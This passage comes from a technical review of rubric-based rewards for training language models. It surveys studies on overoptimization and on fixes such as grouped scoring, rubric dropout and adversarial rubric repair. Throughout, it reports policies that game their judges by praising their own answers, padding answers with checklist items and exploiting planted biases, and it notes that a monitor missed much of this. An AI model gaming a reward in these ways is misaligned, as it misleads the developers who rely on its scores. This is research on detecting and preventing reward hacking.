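2. The writer gives each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault.
3. The policy answers the prompt, and the judge marks each criterion yes or no.
4. A formula combines the marks into one score.

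Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used the formula

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge marks it yes and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of the available points that the answer earns, minus any penalties.

Suppose a prompt describes a girl with repeated pain near the inner corner of her eye, who now has chills and sees double when she looks sideways. The policy answers that she probably has cavernous sinus thrombosis, a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and that this is an emergency. It also wrongly attributes the double vision to optic nerve damage. The rubric below is a simplified version of one from *Chasing the Tail*, with an added penalty.

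| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names cavernous sinus thrombosis | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Describes it as an emergency | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends an urgent scan | 2 | No | 0 |
| Blames the double vision on the optic nerve | −2 | Yes | −2 |

The answer earns 4 of 8 available points, so its reward is 0.5. Removing the error would raise the reward to 0.75, and recommending a scan as well would raise it to 1. The denominator leaves out the penalty because including it would reduce the denominator to 6, and a perfect answer would score 8/6.

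Some developers instead word penalties positively, for example as "does not blame the optic nerve" with a weight of 2. The same answer then scores 6/10, but a blank answer scores 2/10 because it doesn't blame the optic nerve.

GRPO, the usual training method for rubric rewards, compares answers to the same prompt, so the policy learns nothing when all the answers meet the same criteria. A rubric therefore has to distinguish between the answers that the policy currently writes.

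### Criteria for one prompt or for every prompt

The four criteria above fit only one question. A developer can also write general principles, such as "contains no factual errors", and apply them to every answer. These take little work to write, but the judge then has to determine what a correct answer would contain. A criterion that names the diagnosis provides that information.

Criteria written for each prompt have done better than general principles in direct comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that four general principles (correct, complete, concise and helpful) trained a weaker policy than prompt-specific criteria did. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to search the web and write reports with citations. After 500 steps, general principles had raised its average benchmark score from 54.7 to 54.8,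 while criteria based on search results for each question had raised it to 56.7.

General principles can fill gaps in prompt-specific checklists. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

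### Why rubrics might be harder to exploit

The argument that rubrics resist overoptimization has three premises. The first is that an answer is less likely to meet many explicit criteria by accident than to receive a high overall score. If a poor answer has a 30% chance of passing each of ten equally weighted criteria, and the verdicts are independent, it has only a 0.16% chance of passing eight or more. A judge that gives one overall verdict with the same error rate would approve it 30% of the time.

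Independence is hard to achieve because the same judge usually marks every criterion. Rezaei and colleagues discuss policies that learn to praise their own answers, for example by calling their advice the most relevant. If such praise sways the judge on every criterion, ten criteria offer little more protection than one.

The criteria also have to be specific. An answer can pass "discusses benchmarks" by mentioning them in passing, but to pass "mentions benchmarks A and B" it has to name both. Shao and colleagues found that only 22% of the criteria a model wrote without searching the web specified what the answer should contain, compared with 56% when it searched first.

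Finally, the list has to cover what matters. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, then

$$\text{true quality} = \text{rubric points} + \sum_{i\ \text{omitted}} w_i v_i.$$

A rubric can misjudge an answer by at most the total size of the weights on the criteria it omits. Rezaei and colleagues use this to bound the error in each training update. But nobody knows the omitted weights, so nobody can confirm that the bound is small, and the policy can do worse on the omitted criteria without losing reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that a stronger judge doesn't solve this problem.

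The DR Tulu run shows that a quality can decline when its reward is removed. Shao and colleagues turned off a separate citation reward after 650 steps because it slowed training and no longer helped. They restored it at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

The second premise is that a capable judge generalizes better than a small reward model because it has learned from far more than preference comparisons. This helps only if the judge stays accurate on the unusual answers that optimization produces. Results on ordinary answers are mixed. On difficult chat examples from RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, checklist scores from a 72-billion-parameter judge ranked the better answer higher 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a specialized 27-billion-parameter reward model. The gap was wider on safety examples, where the judge was right 71.4% of the time and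 the reward model 93.0%.

Rubrics seem to make weak judges more useful. In one comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. A detailed rubric can therefore make up for some of what a small judge doesn't know.

The third premise is that developers can inspect and repair criteria, which they can't do in the same way with a reward model's parameters. The extra requirement about overviews was one such repair. But a repair works only if somebody notices the fault and the new criterion doesn't open another loophole.

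It is hard to predict a policy's faults before training. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write penalties for likely mistakes, and the trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without these penalties. The researchers suggest that writing good penalties requires knowing how a policy will fail, which is a reason to revise rubrics during training.

### Results with fixed rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* compared rubric-based rewards with rewards from a judge that gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. The policies had 7 billion parameters and trained with GRPO for 300 steps on either medical or science questions, with about 20,000 in each set. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The best rubric method outperformed the overall-score method by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench and 7% (relative) on GPQA-Diamond,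 a set of hard science questions with an answer key.

Part of that advantage came from the reference answers, which the judge giving overall scores did not see. A smaller experiment on 3,500 HealthBench prompts separates the two effects:

| Information behind the reward | Overall score only | Score guided by a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

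Rubrics helped in both conditions, but giving the plain judge a reference answer helped almost as much. Human-written rubrics produced a score of 34.8%, so the model-written ones were about as good.

These results are weaker evidence for the first premise than they appear. In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score instead of marking each criterion separately. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training reward and the HealthBench scores, so the gains there may partly reflect its biases. The science gain is more independent because it was measured against an answer key. All the scores come from finished policies, so they don't show whether quality would have fallen with longer training.

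The checklist study compared rubrics with reward models more directly. The researchers used a 72-billion-parameter model to write checklists for 130,000 instructions and to grade two answers to each instruction. Short programs also checked the answers for requirements such as the use of a keyword. The researchers then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on the clearest pairs, for two passes over the data. The table shows three of the five benchmarks.

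| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | 27-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, share of prompts with every constraint met | 71.4% | 75.3% | 69.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2% | 37.1% | 41.5% |

Only checklist feedback improved the policy on all five benchmarks, including the two not shown. But the reward model did better than checklists on both tests of general helpfulness, so the paper's title holds better for following detailed instructions than for general answer quality. The experiment also provides little evidence about overoptimization, because the policy wrote all its training answers before DPO began, training took only about three hours, and the researchers evaluated the policy only after training.

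### Why errors among the best answers matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (ICLR 2026) presents a theory of which reward errors do the most damage. It starts from the same optimal policy as DPO. That policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so differences in proxy reward among high-scoring answers affect its choices far more than equal differences among low-scoring ones.

Suppose the starting policy's gold scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy rearranges those scores without changing their overall distribution. If $g(u)$ is the gold score of an answer with proxy reward $u$, the optimized policy's average gold score is

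$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,p(u)\,du, \qquad p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)},$$

where $p(u)$ describes how often the optimized policy writes answers with proxy reward $u$.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the answers in the top tenth by proxy reward make up 63% of the optimized policy's output, and those in the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. The table shows the optimized policy's chance of beating a random answer from the starting policy, calculated with the formula for a perfect proxy and for two that reverse the order of answers within one half of the range.

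| KL (nats) | Perfect proxy | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Reversing the order of the bottom half of answers soon makes almost no difference, while reversing the top half produces the familiar rise and fall. The bottom-half example only mixes up bad answers with one another. Errors about bad answers can still do harm, because optimization will favour any bad answer that gets a top score. A rubric must therefore keep bad answers out of the top as well as rank the good ones.

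To apply the theory, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt and had it add criteria to the rubric that distinguished them. Repeating this with answers from 16 strong models made the rubrics more demanding. In the medical example, two answers that had tied at 18 out of 20 scored 25 and 22 out of 27 after refinement, partly because only one recommended urgent imaging.

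They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for two passes over 5,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini grading its answers against the criteria. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's answers with those of a stronger model of the same size.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
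| Rubric refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

An ordinary rubric did no better than a reward model. The advantage came from refining the rubrics, which also made them better at distinguishing between strong answers. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, still less than half, counting ties as errors. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, but HealthBench provides a partly separate check because physicians wrote its criteria.

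Unlike the two studies of fixed rubrics, this one also tracked quality in longer runs, on medicine and finance. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined with one pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics refined with four varied pairs, both measures stayed high for much longer, but overoptimization still appeared late in training. This is good evidence for the weak form of the optimistic claim and evidence against the strong form, at least for these rubrics.

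### Rubrics that change during training

Developers can rewrite a rubric as the policy changes, much as they retrain a reward model in reward refresh. The information for each rewrite usually comes from a language model's comparisons of answers rather than from new human preferences. This makes frequent updates affordable, but any fault the language model doesn't detect remains.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter policy, with human-written rubrics for about 3,400 prompts. At each step, a second model compared eight pairs of answers per prompt. One answer in each pair came from the current policy and the other from either the starting policy or the previous step's policy. This second model turned differences the rubric had missed into new criteria, about eight per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers during three passes over the data.

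| Policy | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Updated, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Updating the rubrics improved results on every measure in the table, but it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by only 2.4 points. Fixed rubrics added 16 points to the raw win rate and nothing to the length-controlled one, so longer answers probably account for much of that gain.

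The researchers also scored the policies ten times per pass on held-out prompts with human-written criteria, and the updated rubrics gave better results than the fixed ones. The benchmark gains come from finished policies, and repeated scoring is more informative than a single final score. But GPT-4.1-mini again did the marking, so its errors could raise the scores.

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu for much longer, running 4,000 steps over 70 days, or 14.5 passes over the prompts. The initial criteria for each prompt came from a web search and stayed in place throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 read eight answers along with the searches behind them, and wrote new criteria for strengths and faults that the rubric did not cover. The method then dropped any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same, and kept up to five whose scores varied most.

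In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a policy on a single request for a survey of a research field. The initial rubric's only criterion was a mention of the field's first paper. Some answers began to include irrelevant Python code, which the fixed rubric did not penalize. With evolving criteria, GPT-4.1 added a penalty for the code, and the share of answers containing code fell.

The average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 59.6 after 1,000 steps and 65.6 at the end. Most of the benchmarks used judges other than GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge, which makes the gain more convincing. It is also one of the longest sustained improvements in any public experiment with rubrics. But the researchers stopped training when the gains began to level off, so the run doesn't show what happens after that point.

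It also does not show how much the evolving criteria protected the policy from overoptimization. In a comparison over 2,500 steps, fixed search-based rubrics finished as much as two points behind evolving ones, and the gap grew with training. But Shao and colleagues do not report that quality fell with the fixed rubrics, so the evolving rubrics may have taught the policy more rather than prevented overoptimization.

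Evolving rubrics, like reward refresh, can fail to correct a fault that every answer to a prompt shares. A penalty for the fault lowers all the scores equally, so DR Tulu's method drops the criterion. Comparing current answers with the starting policy's, as Rezaei and colleagues did in one version of their method, could reveal the fault. Even then, GRPO can't correct it until the policy writes at least one answer without it.

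| Study | Policy | Length | Gold measure | Run without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | 7 billion | 300 steps, final scores only | GPT-4o-mini and an answer key | Overall scores from a judge, final results only |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | 7 billion | Two passes of DPO, final scores only | Five benchmarks | Reward models, final results only |
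| *Chasing the Tail* | 8 billion | Two passes, plus longer runs with curves | GPT-4.1 and expert-written criteria | Initial rubrics peak early, then fall |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 7 billion | Three passes, with ten measurements in each | Held-out criteria and public benchmarks | Fixed rubrics score lower |
| Shao and colleagues | 8 billion | 4,000 steps, with a 2,500-step comparison | Four benchmarks, mostly with other judges | Fixed rubrics up to two points lower |

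## What happens when rubric rewards are optimized for longer

DR Tulu kept improving for 4,000 steps, but in several experiments from 2026, policies trained on fixed rubrics began to write worse answers within a few hundred. This can happen in two ways. The judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it can apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important. Let $R$ be the training judge's score for an answer, $R^*$ the score that a perfectly accurate judge would give it on the same rubric, and $q$ the answer's true quality on the same scale. Then

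$$R - q = \underbrace{(R - R^*)}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(R^* - q)}_{\text{rubric omission}}.$$

A better judge reduces only the first term, so it matters which of the two grows during training.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, measured the two separately. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical or science questions, each with its own rubric. Training lasted five passes over the questions, or 475 steps in medicine. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate open model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policies' answers on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

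On the starting policy's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%. To see what happened to those errors under optimization, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. It is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}.$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts, and $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. $N_i$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at step $t$ but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_i$ is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

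Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, using only the weak judge. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

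The rate could also rise without any new exploitation. A policy's answers vary between checkpoints, so the judge newly credits some criteria by accident, and these accidents make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows. Scores on HealthBench suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The weak-judge policy lost a quarter of its gain there by step 450. The strong-judge policy's score rose from 21.4% to 31.9% at step 350 and was 31.6% at step 450, which fits a plateau better than the paper's description of improvement through the last checkpoint.

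The panel is not clearly more accurate than the strong judge. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as each panel member did, while the weak judge agreed less. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the panel. But counting only unanimous rejections also misses any error that even one panel member shares.

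The judges' errors followed a few patterns. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend an urgent scan and explain why. A judge might give credit for the recommendation alone, infer an explanation that the answer never states, or accept a general remark about scans. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and didn't change much with training.

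Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled answers $y$, and measured how much less likely each answer would be without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})}{\text{number of tokens in } y}.$$

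This gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as if it had been given the rubric. In the four main runs, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. The training judge's score didn't show when the panel's score had peaked, because it was at or near its own highest at the end of every run. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to find faults in the rubric, because the gap is measured against the rubric.

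### Known biases in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single known bias in each run. They call the set-up CHERRL. A 27-billion-parameter model graded each answer against a rubric, and the same model, with a different prompt, checked for one irrelevant feature. The reward was

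$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with four different biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The full reward kept climbing, while the clean score levelled off or fell. The table shows when exploitation began. The odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

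| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite or reassuring closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |

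Policies found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. Ordinary learning makes such features more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often and learns to produce them. Six runs are too few to establish the exact relationship, but when the biases took effect matters for judging other experiments, because a 300-step run, the length Gunjal and colleagues used, would have ended before three of the six had any visible effect.

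Exploitation also made training less effective. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy started at 31.7% and reached 33.3% without a planted bias, but finished at 23.7% when the judge rewarded self-praise. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8%, 47.4% and 36.1%. Two other health runs with planted biases ended slightly above the starting score, so a developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have seen an improvement. In the self-praise run on instructions, the score on Arena-Hard, which uses a judge to compare whole answers, hardly changed even though the IFBench score fell.

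These experiments show how quickly a policy can find a flaw, but not how often real judges have flaws this large. Half a point is a very large bonus when the rest of the reward comes from a rubric score, though changing it to 0.3 or 1.0 did not affect the order of discovery. The clean score also only roughly approximates a gold score, because it comes from the same model that supplies most of the reward.

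Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether other models could detect the exploitation from training logs, without seeing the separate scores. An agent that compared early and late answers detected it in all six runs and estimated when it started to within 20 steps on average. A monitor that examined individual checkpoints and read the policy's reasoning missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing the monitor the reward did not help.

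### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

In the medical run with the strong judge, the exploitation rate didn't grow, and the HealthBench score rose by about half without a later decline. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare the final policy's answers with the starting policy's. The models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

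The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the average ratings changed from the start to the end of training.

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
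| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Each of the three models independently rated the trained policy higher for completeness but lower overall. The overall rating fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and 1 point with the strong one. In science, the drops were about 1.7 and 0.3 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. They sorted 12,956 medical criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, while only 8.6% rewards avoiding something, such as a false statement. Listing facts that a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or rambling. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the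 share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became 2.8 times as long.

Longer answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise much as the policy met more of the inclusion criteria. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average, and an answer with 56 has nearly three. Across checkpoints, meeting more inclusion criteria correlated at 0.20 with the number of false claims and had almost no correlation with the share that were false. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by training on a more balanced rubric.

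The instructions to the rubric-free judges probably explain some of their preference for the starting policy. The judges had to score conciseness and relevance before giving an overall rating, and they scored factual correctness by the number of errors instead of the error rate. They were also told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. This is a reasonable view of good medical advice, but other readers might value the extra detail more. The result shows that the rubric and a sensible alternative standard lead to very different judgments, but it doesn't show that the trained policy's answers were worse for every purpose.

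The HealthBench score is inconclusive because the benchmark's own criteria have a milder form of the same imbalance, with inclusion accounting for 76.1% of the weight. On HealthBench prompts, the judges without a rubric again preferred the starting policy, but by a much smaller margin.

### Easy criteria and critical ones

A rubric can include the most important requirement and still give a higher score to an answer that misses it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this to the usual practice of adding up points. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One answer meets the five that concern urgency, including a clear instruction to seek care now, and scores 0.5. Another omits that instruction but meets seven easier criteria and scores 0.7.

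The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies with such a reward for 300 steps, without a KL penalty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded their HealthBench answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each case. Appropriateness uses separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. Averaged over three training seeds, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

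When the researchers retrained the smaller policy and saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, then to 23.8 by step 300. A short run was therefore enough to cause most of the decline, even though the ordinary HealthBench score kept improving.

Before training began, the researchers edited the starting policy's answers and could already see the incentive. Naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

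Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, the answer that covers urgency would still earn 0.5. If the other answer meets four of the five urgency criteria and three of the remaining five, it completes neither group and earns nothing. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care.

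| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter policy | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Points added up, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
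| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the criteria combine recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage. An overall score for the whole checklist worked as well as ProRubric, so strict grouping isn't essential. Shortening the answers barely helped, but length could still be a cause, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the starting policy's.

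*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents these results as an alternative to the omission explanation, but one of its experiments also supports omission. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which rewarded the policy for answering the question directly, staying within its scope and suiting the answer to the user. When points were simply added up, this criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1, so the two repairs at least partly complement each other. Even with both, the policy ended 11 points below where it had started. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures.

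A KL penalty could also limit the damage. With ordinary rubrics, a strong penalty kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4 because the policy had changed little. ProRubric with a weaker penalty offered a better compromise, with appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers from the rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the rubrics were still useful for selecting training examples.

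The harm also depended on the subject. The researchers had two models compare answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each model preferred the starting policy's answers to those of the policy trained on ordinary rubrics, excluding ties.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Creative and practical writing | 0% | 1.4% |

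On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy, so rubric training doesn't generally make answers worse. On science tasks, the trained policy's answers were more complete but more repetitive, and the two judges reached nearly opposite verdicts on whether that was an improvement, so relying on a single gold judge may be misleading.

### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can more easily exploit a weak criterion that is worth the same points at every step. *Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent this by leaving a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step. Within a step, it scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. The judge still grades the whole rubric, so the method adds no judge calls.

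The argument for randomly leaving out criteria is that broad improvements then give a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Suppose an answer beats another by 4 points, and each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out. The average lead is then 2 points, wherever the original lead came from. If it came from one criterion worth 4 points, the lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2. If it came from four criteria worth 1 point each, the standard deviation is only 1. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

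The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge on separate benchmarks. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, described earlier, the training judge's score climbed to 72% while the gold score fell. The table compares the peak gold score with the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
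|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not end it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The policies trained with dropout earned about as much reward on the training prompts as the one trained without it, so dropout did not work simply by slowing training down. When the 8-billion-parameter runs were extended to two full passes over the data, the policies with dropout stayed ahead of the one without it.

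In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria produced a slightly lower score late in training than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most also did worse than the ordinary reward. Dropout can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric, because it only chooses among those already there.

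Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, and ordinary dropout may remove only one copy. If it removes each copy with a 50% chance, it removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together. In the paper's main comparison, block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and policy size.

Block dropout's 2.8-point gain over ordinary dropout came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, the only setting that the researchers ran twice, and the two runs gave opposite results. In the later run, block dropout averaged 25.9% and ordinary dropout 23.1%. In the earlier run, ordinary dropout was ahead, by 26.2% to 25.1%. The unprotected policy averaged 23.2%, so ordinary dropout improved on it by 3 points in one run and not at all in the other. This variation makes the smaller medical gains hard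 to distinguish from chance. The 7-point science gain at 8 billion parameters is more convincing, although it also comes from one run.

### Repairing rubrics before training

A developer can have another model search for gaps in a rubric before the policy finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search in a loop. An attacking model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious flaw. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric. The loop keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the revision preserves the valid criteria. It runs for at most seven rounds per prompt.

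In one of their examples, the question is what the capital of France is. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the city's name. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing actual flawed answers. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

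Yang and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. Their rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The 7-billion-parameter policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 31.9% using the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics. These results are evidence that the rubrics are better, but only indirect evidence about overoptimization, because all the scores come from finished policies. An attacker with seven attempts may miss loopholes that a policy finds over thousands of updates, and the repair can't fix a flaw that the quality judge doesn't detect.

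### How far the results can be trusted

The most serious objection is that the gold judges are themselves language models. None of the three studies that found a decline in medicine had physicians compare the policies' answers from before and after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' grades on HealthBench nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another, but it did much worse than they did on criteria about how complex an answer should be. That weakness matters because training made the answers much longer.

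Errors in a gold judge can also hide a decline. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a model from the training judge's own family, the measured loss of appropriateness shrank from 28.1 points to 8.2. The judges still all found a decline in medicine, so a real decline there is more likely than not, but their scores give little basis for saying exactly how large it was.

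The policies were also small, and the larger ones did not clearly do better. The exploitation rate rose by about the same amount at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and appropriateness fell at least as far at 8 billion as at 4 billion. A frontier policy might exploit the judge less because it can meet more criteria properly. But the judges in these experiments were generally much more capable than the policies they graded, and a company training its strongest model can't count on having such a judge. The flat exploitation rate under the strong judge might therefore not hold for a frontier policy.

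Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration with only one seed, so their error bars reflect variation across test prompts but not across training runs. The two runs of the 4-billion-parameter policy in *Rubric Dropout* show that variation between training runs can be as large as a remedy's apparent benefit. Using a single seed casts less doubt on the decline itself, because appropriateness fell by more than 25 points on all three seeds in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and the seeds differed by only about 4 points.

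| Study | Policy | Length | Gold measure | Run without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | 400 to 475 steps in medicine | Three frontier judges and HealthBench | With the weak judge, HealthBench peaks at step 200, then falls |
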